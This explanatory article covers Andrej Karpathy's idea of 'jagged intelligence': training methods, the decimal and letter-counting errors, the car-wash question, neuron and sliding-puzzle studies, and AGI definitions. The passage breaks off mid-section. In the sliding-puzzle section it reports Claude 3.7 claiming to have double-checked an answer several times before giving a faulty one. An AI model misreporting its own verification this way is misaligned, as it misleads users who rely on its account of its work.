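# Karpathy's "jagged intelligence" and the uneven abilities of large language models

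## Karpathy's July 2024 post and his later explanation

"Jagged intelligence" is a term for the uneven abilities of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can solve a hard mathematics problem and then miscount the letters in an ordinary word. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term on 25 July 2024, in a post on the social network X. People have since used it in debates about how reliable LLMs are, how fast they will improve and whether they amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability.

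Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later Tesla's director of AI, where he led the computer vision team behind the Autopilot driving system. After leaving Tesla in 2022, he became one of the best-known public teachers of AI. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to work on the large training runs that give its models their core knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). All of his statements below predate that move.

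### How developers train a language model

Before an LLM receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits, and replaces each token with a number. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model that receives "barrier" as one or two tokens does not receive its seven letters separately.

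*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the stages of training in order. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast collection of text and adjust its internal settings, or weights, so that it predicts the next token better. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. These two later stages use little computing power compared with pretraining.

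In 2025 the leading developers added another training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The program might run code against a set of tests or compare a final number with the known answer, so nobody has to write out the ideal steps. According to Karpathy, models trained this way began to split problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work, because those habits earned rewards. Since automatic checks are hard to cheat on, developers could run this stage for much longer than the ones based on human ratings, and he attributed most of the year's progress to it.

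Developers and outside testers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

### The post of 25 July 2024

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy gave four examples of what he called "very dumb problems". Two days earlier, a model had answered incorrectly when asked which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Models made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that accept images could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

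These failures were strange by comparison with people. Karpathy wrote that a person's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood, though he later endorsed a cartoon that shows human intelligence as jagged too, in its own way. The correlation between abilities lets a teacher or an employer infer one skill from another. For example, they can assume that someone who can do calculus can also compare two decimals. That inference is unreliable with an LLM. Karpathy added that it is not always obvious which tasks will work, though a user can develop some intuition over time.

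Karpathy did not think the failures were fundamental, though other researchers disagree. He thought fixing them would take more work at every level of the system, not just larger models. The biggest gap, in his view, was a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", which he blamed on how developers trained models after pretraining, largely by having them imitate human labelers. When labelers write confident example answers, they draw on their own knowledge, but the model learns to sound confident whether or not it has that knowledge.

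Karpathy pointed to Meta's technical report on its Llama 3.1 models as an example of a better approach. Meta's researchers generated questions from passages in the pretraining data, sampled several answers from the model, checked them against the passage, and trained the model to decline questions that it kept getting wrong. A model with reliable information about its own weak points could decline to count letters, or write a line of code to count them, but it would still be bad at counting letters itself. A lack of self-knowledge helps explain why a model gives a wrong answer with full confidence, but it explains much less about why the model's abilities are so uneven.

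Karpathy advised users to give LLMs tasks the models are good at, watch for jagged edges and keep a human in the loop, especially in products that people depend on.

### The jagged frontier of 2023

In *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) concluded that an earlier paper probably inspired Karpathy's coinage. O'Toole used timestamps to reconstruct Karpathy's exchange with Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Karpathy posted at 1:50 p.m. At 1:53, Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had written a paper the year before about the "jagged frontier" of AI. At 2:13, Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it.

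That paper was *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland III, Mollick and six colleagues. It defines the frontier as the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its abilities. Its evidence came from a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

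On 18 realistic consulting tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher. The researchers also set one task outside the frontier, a business case that required combining figures with interview notes. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

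The experiment measured people working with a model, whereas Karpathy was describing the model alone. This makes the drop in performance on the outside task more worrying, since trained professionals could have rejected the model's answers and often did not. But the researchers used only one such task, and they picked it because GPT-4 would do badly on it. The result shows that such tasks exist and that the model's answers to them can mislead experts, but not how common these tasks are.

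### Verifiability, ghosts and benchmarks

By late 2025 Karpathy explained the unevenness in terms of training rather than self-knowledge. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) said that anyone forecasting which jobs the computers of the 1980s would take over should have asked whether a programmer could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. He argued that for neural networks the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because a model can then practise the task.

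A model can practice a task only if the task is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Resettable means the model can start a fresh attempt, efficient means many attempts are practical, and rewardable means an automatic process can score each attempt. Writing a small computer function meets all three conditions, because a model can try thousands of times in an hour and a test suite can score each one. Choosing a strategy for a company meets none of them, because one attempt may take years, the market does not reset, and no program can score the outcome.

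When a model can't practice a task, it has to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. Karpathy held that this difference between tasks causes the jagged frontier. Models improve quickly at mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, possibly surpassing the best experts. They lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

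A month later, Karpathy explained the same idea by comparing what had shaped each kind of mind. He wrote that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than growing animals. Evolution tuned human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while training tunes an LLM to imitate human text, collect rewards on mathematical puzzles and win votes on LM Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of rival models. Because these pressures differ so much, there was little reason to expect LLMs and humans to have the same strengths.

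In the December essay, Karpathy also argued that a benchmark is "almost by construction" a task that a model can practise, because it has an answer key. He said that teams at the labs build training tasks close to the popular benchmarks, which produces a spike of ability in exactly what those benchmarks test, even if no test questions are copied. He reported a general loss of trust in benchmarks, and asked what it would look like for a model to excel on all of them and still fall short of AGI.

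The verifiability theory does not easily explain the examples that started the discussion. A few lines of code can determine which of two decimals is larger, how often a letter occurs in a word, whether a tic-tac-toe move throws away the game and whether two circles overlap. Models failed all four tasks, even though each is resettable, quick to run and easy to score.

Timing resolves part of the difficulty. Karpathy calls OpenAI's o1 the first demonstration of an RLVR model, and it appeared in late 2024, some months after his post. The models he had mocked had not been trained this way. So verifiability may well predict which weaknesses will shrink quickly once somebody trains on them, but it cannot explain why they existed in the first place. The cause of the 9.11 error in particular has to be sought inside the models.

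### What the labs choose to train

Karpathy offered an explanation for jaggedness at AI Ascent, an event that the investment firm Sequoia held in San Francisco on 20 April 2026 (*AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He said it comes from some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care", according to both his own edited transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) and a rawer one by a third party, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). Plenty of tasks would be easy to score automatically, he said, but labs build training environments for the ones with economic value, and code has a great deal of it. A verifiable task without economic value may never enter the training mix.

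This explains why models could fail at comparing decimals in 2024 even though the task was verifiable. No lab was giving them that kind of practice on it. Karpathy's example of a failure that had since been fixed was counting the letters in "strawberry", which models famously got wrong until, as he put it, the labs patched it. In his new example, a person wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to drive or walk. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Karpathy found it absurd that a leading model could "refactor a 100,000-line codebase or find zero-day vulnerabilities" and still recommend walking. (Zero-day vulnerabilities are security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.) In the rawer transcript he names the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but in his edited version he refers only to state-of-the-art models, which "may" say walk.

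### How models answer the car-wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the question came from a user of the social network Mastodon, who asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and got "walk" from all four. The question spread widely, and several people then tested it more carefully.

The broadest test is Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, from Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten runs, five chose it every time and 33 never did. Nearly all the wrong answers rested on the same reasoning, that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people through the polling company Rapidata, and 71.5% said drive, which is better than most of the models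 did but much lower than one might expect.

Karpathy had himself offered a simpler explanation for some of the viral failures. Ten days before the Sequoia event, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about LLMs, quoted a post in which Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which gets easy questions wrong, with its best paid coding model, which can restructure a whole codebase in an hour. Willison noted that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024, so the clips users laughed at showed a system two years out of date.

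That is a fair correction to the video clips, but it does not explain Wunderlich's results, where the models' scores did not follow their age or general strength. Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models, all strong recent systems, were right ten times out of ten. So was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model. GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

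A controlled experiment in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives a better idea of what goes wrong. The researchers took seven models and compared the probability that each assigned to the word "walk" with the probability it assigned to "drive":

$$s = \log p(\text{WALK}) - \log p(\text{DRIVE})$$

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive". With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, where "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", to 13.8. Larger models were not consistently better.

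The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and ran the same sweep for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. A model that applied the requirement properly would favor driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay flat. No model behaved this way. Mentioning a car wash instead of a coffee shop lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, and the rest of the variation came from distance. The need for the car therefore made walking only modestly less favored, when it should have ruled walking out. Consistent with this, hiding or contradicting the distance pushed every model toward "drive".

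The one exception at 100 meters was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which favored driving on all six phrasings. In Wunderlich's test, the same model answered "drive" in one of ten runs. Differences in distance and format were enough to reverse the result, so a single screenshot of a right or wrong answer is weak evidence about a model.

Later models did better on the original wording, at least in single runs. Opper published "drive" answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models continued to have trouble with other wordings. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 retest by chorrocks, most systems still failed.

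The largest follow-up, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), generalizes the trick to 1,145 questions in which a plan is impossible for an everyday reason, but the numbers and details can lead the model to start calculating. In one type of question, someone carries water in a slotted spoon; in another, someone refuels a battery-electric car at a petrol station. In July 2026 the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused to go along with the plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models scored below 30%.

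These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that had made a strong model fail. In the failures, models often had the common sense they needed but didn't use it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, pointed out the problem and then carried out the impossible task anyway on 44.0% of all the questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact, models could often supply it. A short added instruction also closed much of the gap. All these tests predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so they establish the weakness only up to the middle of that year.

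### Can the account be checked?

The car-wash question is weaker evidence for the verifiability explanation than it first seems. Karpathy had listed common sense among the abilities that lag, but this question has one correct answer, and a program can mark it. Wu and colleagues generated more than a thousand similar questions with a largely automatic process, including a model that judged the answers. A lab could presumably turn such a process into a training environment. If so, the weakness falls under the "labs care" half of Karpathy's account, which is much harder to test.

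Labs disclose little about their training, so outsiders usually have to guess at it from the results. Karpathy did this in the talk. He had tried to get models to simplify a small program as far as possible, and they failed, which felt to him like being outside the "RL circuits", the areas that reinforcement learning had covered. He suspected that the labs don't reward elegant code. He may well be right, but his evidence that this training was missing was the same failure he was trying to explain. If a model's strengths and weaknesses are taken as proof of what a lab cared about, no result could count against the theory.

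Chess is Karpathy's best example because the evidence includes more than the models' performance. Many people took the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a sign of general progress. Karpathy attributed it to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to pretraining, which, according to the rawer transcript, he had seen on the internet. OpenAI disclosed part of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure does not show how much of the improvement those games caused. Finding out would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the games and one without.

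The chess example also shows that "labs care" covers more than reinforcement learning. The games went into the pretraining data, from which the model only learned to predict the next move in a record. It was not rewarded for winning.

The half of Karpathy's account that concerns verifiability is easier to test. He told the founders in the audience that if they could build a scored environment for a neglected task, they could train a model on it themselves and expect it to improve, whatever the big labs were doing. Anyone with an openly available model can try this, and if the model didn't improve at a task that met all three of his conditions, that would be evidence against him.

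## Why a model can fail an easy problem: 9.11, 9.9 and a sliding puzzle

9.9 is larger than 9.11, which is easy to see once 9.9 is written as 9.90. But in many kinds of text 9.11 comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, September 11 falls after September 9, and in the Bible verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. An LLM's pretraining data contains all of these, so one guess is that the model answers wrongly because it orders the numbers as if they were versions, dates or verses. To test that guess, researchers have to look at what the model computes while it answers.

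### The Bible-verse neurons

An LLM consists of layers of small units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The output *a* is the neuron's activation, which later layers use. Some neurons have high activations mainly on text about one subject, so researchers can label them.

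In October 2024, the research lab Transluce used a language model to describe every neuron in another one, Meta's small, openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Transluce's researchers then used such descriptions to investigate the decimal error.

Transluce gave the model 1,280 comparisons of decimals, and it got 55% of them right, barely better than chance. All of its errors came on questions where the second number had more than one digit after the decimal point. Accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers switched off 500 neurons linked to Bible verses, but changed little when they switched off randomly chosen neurons. Intervening on more than one group of neurons at once raised accuracy to 79% according to the table in Transluce's write-up, or 77% according to its text.

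The comparison with random neurons shows that these particular neurons contributed to the wrong answers, and that the gain did not come from disturbing the network in general. These neurons were only part of the cause, since the model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong without them.

It is less clear what the neurons were doing. The most obvious explanation is that the model treated 9.11 as a verse number. The researchers noted that too many active concepts might instead have distracted it, in which case removing some would help regardless of what they stood for. A neuron labeled "Bible verses" may also have other roles, and the researchers may have fitted their choice of neurons too closely to these questions. Results from one small model from 2024 cannot establish why ChatGPT or any other system made the same mistake.

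The method did lead one user to a similar explanation for a letter-counting error. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, the user described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting zero. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that a strong, unrelated association can interfere with a simple task.

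### A model that solves hard boards and fails easy ones

A sliding puzzle is a cleaner test because each tile number has only one meaning. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, from scratch to play it.

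Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a made-up language of 17 tokens: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board. Each token after that gave the next tile to slide, until a full stop marked the puzzle as solved. A conventional program, which Bhatia calls the teacher, solved a million random boards step by step. The network learned to predict the next token in the teacher's solutions, with no other text in its training data.

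On 3,000 new random boards, the trained model matched the teacher's solution move for move on 2,996. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed the last two, a 99.9% success rate. The test boards were not among the million it trained on, which are only about 0.00001% of all possible boards, so it had not memorized the answers.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, then lost by trying to slide a blocked tile. It also lost when the board was already solved and the correct output was a single full stop. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its output showed no sign of the mistake.

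The explanation starts with counting. The tiles and the empty square can be arranged in 16! ways, half of which legal moves can turn into the solved board:

$$\frac{16!}{2} = 10{,}461{,}394{,}944{,}000$$

Most of these arrangements need at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million probably contained none. The boards the model failed on are much rarer. Only two boards are one move from the solution. With the solved board, there are three out of ten trillion, and a million random draws would have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of including any of them.

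Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples a model was trained on. Every solution in the training data passes through a nearly solved board just before the full stop, but the model was never trained on a sentence whose first 16 tokens described one. A person who understood the puzzle would not care how the board got into that state. The model seems to have learned only how the teacher's solutions continue from a well-scrambled start.

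Bhatia points out that this is the opposite of how people learn, since a six-year-old could solve the board one move from the end. A good test score can also mislead. The 3,000 test boards came from the same random process as the training boards and had the same gap, so the 99.9% score did not reveal it.

### From the toy model to real ones

Bhatia's experiment shows that a jagged pattern can arise from the choice of training examples alone, since the puzzle involves no ambiguous decimals, oddly tokenized words or human raters rewarding a confident tone. The experiment does not show that any particular commercial model fails for this reason. Commercial models train on a large part of the internet, which includes explanations of sliding puzzles and presumably some very easy puzzles. They can also write out intermediate steps before answering, and many can write and run programs.

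That last ability can change the result. In September 2026, the blog Math Misery? gave Claude Fable 5.1 a number maze on a honeycomb board (*Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?*, 2026). The model wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT gave up on the same puzzle, though the blogger suspected that it had run out of time on a limited plan. Bhatia's GPT couldn't write a program because its vocabulary consisted only of tile moves.

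Without tools, larger models have had trouble with sliding puzzles too. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of the same game. When a model failed on its first attempt, the researchers gave it feedback and more attempts. This helped in some cases, such as GPT-5-Thinking with one kind of prompt and the most generous feedback, but the gains were slow and took a lot of computation. An earlier forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes Claude 3.7 claiming to have double-checked its answer to a small sliding puzzle several times before giving a faulty one. These failures look different from those of Bhatia's toy GPT, which had mastered all but the easiest cases, because the large models struggled with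 the puzzle in general.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

A closer match comes from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a July 2025 paper by Malek, Ge and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton. They collected 97 well-known logic puzzles from the internet and edited each one just enough to make the answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Proving that they can't takes some work. Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the color counts by either zero or three. For all the chameleons to become one color, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start out as a multiple of three. The starting differences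 are 2, 2 and 4, so this is impossible. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and then all the chameleons are maroon.

Four human annotators marked the answers of ten models, and every model did worse on the easy versions.

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Unpuzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
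| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The wrong answers often contained pieces of the original solution. The annotators found assumptions or steps from the famous version in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 unpuzzle answers and in 38 of o1's. o1 gave 22 wrong answers by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon unpuzzle, it reached the right answer for a bad reason. It worked through the original's argument about remainders and showed that this no longer led to a contradiction, but its answer left out the simple solution, in which the purple and yellow chameleons pair off.

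To check whether the models could solve these easy problems in any form, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea fans who switch to the third team whenever two rivals meet. All nine models in this test did better on the disguised versions than on the unpuzzles. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, so familiar wording was clearly hurting it. o3 rose only from 75% to 80%, a difference of about three questions. On this smaller set, o3 also did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles, where it scored 73%.

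So the title's claim holds for all the models of that period, but to different degrees. Models from 2024 such as GPT-4o usually failed the trivial versions. The best models of mid-2025 usually solved them, but still got them wrong more often than the hard versions.

Malek and colleagues also found failures with a much less exotic cause. If a model has a probability *p* of making an error at each step, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

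$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. In one of their tasks, a model had to say which of four sets of values makes a logical formula true. o1 was always right on short formulas with 16 variables, but on the longest ones it was right only 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The individual steps were no harder in the longer formulas. People also make slips on long, tedious tasks, so this kind of failure is less strange than the one with the chameleons.

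### Are the failures fundamental?

Since his July 2024 post, Karpathy has held that developers can train such failures away. A written summary of his April 2026 talk, which he published and MarketNews reposted, lists data coverage as a further factor alongside verifiability and the labs' priorities. The toy model fits this account well. Easy boards are perfectly verifiable, but the training data contained almost none. Adding a few thousand would very probably fix this particular failure.

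He does not think every weakness is of this kind. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he said the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), one reader's paraphrase of the conversation, Karpathy argued that some of them, including the lack of continual learning (learning that carries on after training), would need new algorithms because larger models and more reinforcement learning won't be enough.

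Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more pessimistic about the whole approach. In her *Yale Review* essay, also titled *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the inconsistency "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs", which learn by passively predicting text, while people actively explore the world and care what happens in it. One of her examples is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but models did substantially worse on problems with details like this added.

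Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases they have not practiced. He called this "a very fundamental thing". Mitchell takes him to mean that there are no easy fixes.

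Sutskever explained the problem by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first, only more so. He considered the objection that people learn quickly because evolution has prepared them. He said this might explain walking or seeing, but not mathematics or coding, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

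But Sutskever thinks the problem can be solved. A few minutes later he said, "I think it can be done", and cited the existence of people as proof, though he declined to say how. By "fundamental" he seems to mean that the current training methods cause the problem, so more of the same training will not fix it. That puts him closer to Karpathy than Mitchell's essay suggests. Both men think that labs get strong performance where they concentrate their training, and both expect some weaknesses to require new ideas. They differ on how much of the unevenness will require them.

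Mitchell's position has become harder to defend in its broadest form. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus describes his "intellectual whiplash" at reading another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, and then seeing such models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 one such model solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. Malek and colleagues note that the Apple paper also had design flaws, including some puzzles with no solution. These successes show what models can do at their best, but Mitchell's complaint is about the gaps between their strengths, where a model that can prove a new theorem can still get the chameleon problem wrong.

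### What fixing "strawberry" proves

Leading models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, which for Karpathy's side shows that nothing in the design of an LLM makes the task impossible. Mitchell's side can answer that a system that generalized well would not have needed separate attention to one word, and that having to fix famous examples one at a time is what we would expect if models generalized poorly.

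We can't decide between them from the fix alone, because a lab could have achieved it in very different ways. The model might have picked up the answer "three" from the many web pages that discuss this question, which would help with only that word. Or it might have learned to spell a word out letter by letter before counting, or to write a line of code, either of which would help with any word. We can tell these possibilities apart by asking a similar question that isn't famous.

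In 2025, Malek and colleagues asked seven models to count how often one letter occurs in a paragraph. Each model had five attempts at each of 20 paragraphs. o1 succeeded on all of them, while none of the others managed more than 30%, even though all seven could count how often a whole word occurs in a short paragraph at least 95% of the time. The researchers suspected that tokenization caused the failures. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model like o1, scored 5% on the shorter paragraphs and zero on the longer ones, so training a model to reason evidently did not automatically teach it to count letters. But o1's perfect score shows that an LLM can learn to count letters in whole paragraphs, not just in a single famous word.

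The unpuzzles are better evidence for Karpathy's side than "strawberry" is. Malek and colleagues wrote them by hand and tested the models before publication, so no lab could have trained on those exact questions. The share of correct answers still rose from 19.6% with GPT-4o to 74.2% with o3, released less than a year later, so OpenAI's changes helped with problems they had not specifically targeted. Models have continued to improve on simple questions since then. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models answered 96% to 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single attempt.

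None of this shows how much a given fix helps with problems it didn't target, which is what the two sides disagree about. Outsiders know too little about commercial training data to tell whether a model has learned a new skill or has seen many examples of a topic. Bhatia's small GPT would allow a proper test. Someone could add only boards one move from the solution to its training data, then try it on boards five or ten moves away. If it solved those too, the new examples would have taught it something general about finishing the puzzle, not just how to solve the boards it had been given.

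## What uneven abilities do to the definition of AGI

Even if developers can eventually train these gaps away, the gaps make it hard to say whether today's models count as AGI. A person's abilities tend to go together, so their average is a rough guide to each one. A model can reach the human average by being far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), points out that "human-level" AI is not necessarily "human-like". Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on whether the definition is based on its average score, its weakest ability, or how much paid work it can do.

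### Averaging ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It measures progress by averaging scores on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results by looking at which skills vary together. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as deciding whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger.

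| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

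The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, stayed at zero. Users therefore had to explain the context again in every interaction.

Developers work around the problem by giving the model a lot of text at once, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which makes the system look more general than it is. They argue that supplying so much text is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Their argument concerns the methods of 2025, and their scores are also dated because OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5.

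### One invented profile, three verdicts

A hypothetical system that gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would count as AGI under some of the definitions but not others.

A system that cannot retain anything new could still average 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly this case and warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system like this should count as generally intelligent.

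Hendrycks and colleagues' definition reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%. Each of the ten abilities contributes at most 10%, so a system that falls short on any of them does not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, likewise concludes that the models tested in 2025 do not pass, because the definition requires parity across the full profile. The averaging matters only for scores below 100%, which people use to judge how far away AGI is.

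Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to that use of the average, because it lets strengths make up for a total failure elsewhere. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* stands for the score on each of the *n* abilities. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* decreases, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. Fourati's summary measure averages the results over all values of *p* between −1 and 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's figure, which is one point above the published total.

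The objection to averaging is sound, but the size of the penalty in these stricter scores is partly arbitrary. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Using one billionth instead would have halved that score and lowered GPT-5's summary score too.

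The invented system's capability floor, meaning its level in its weakest area, is zero, the same as that of a system that can do nothing. Fourati rejects the lowest score alone as a practical measure because it changes only when the weakest ability improves.

The economic definition is based on work instead of abilities. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". We can't tell from the invented scores alone whether a system meets that standard, because it matters which ability is missing. A system that could not hear might still do most office work, but one that could not remember last week would struggle in any job that people learn over months, unless it could get by with good notes. The two systems would rate the same under an average or a floor.

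Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI because a narrow product like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a good argument against defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they considered a threshold of $100 billion. It is weaker against OpenAI's public definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most kinds of work, because no phone does that.

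### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

None of these definitions measures unevenness itself. Morris and colleagues propose a number for it, the jaggedness index, which they calculate in three steps.

First, they convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

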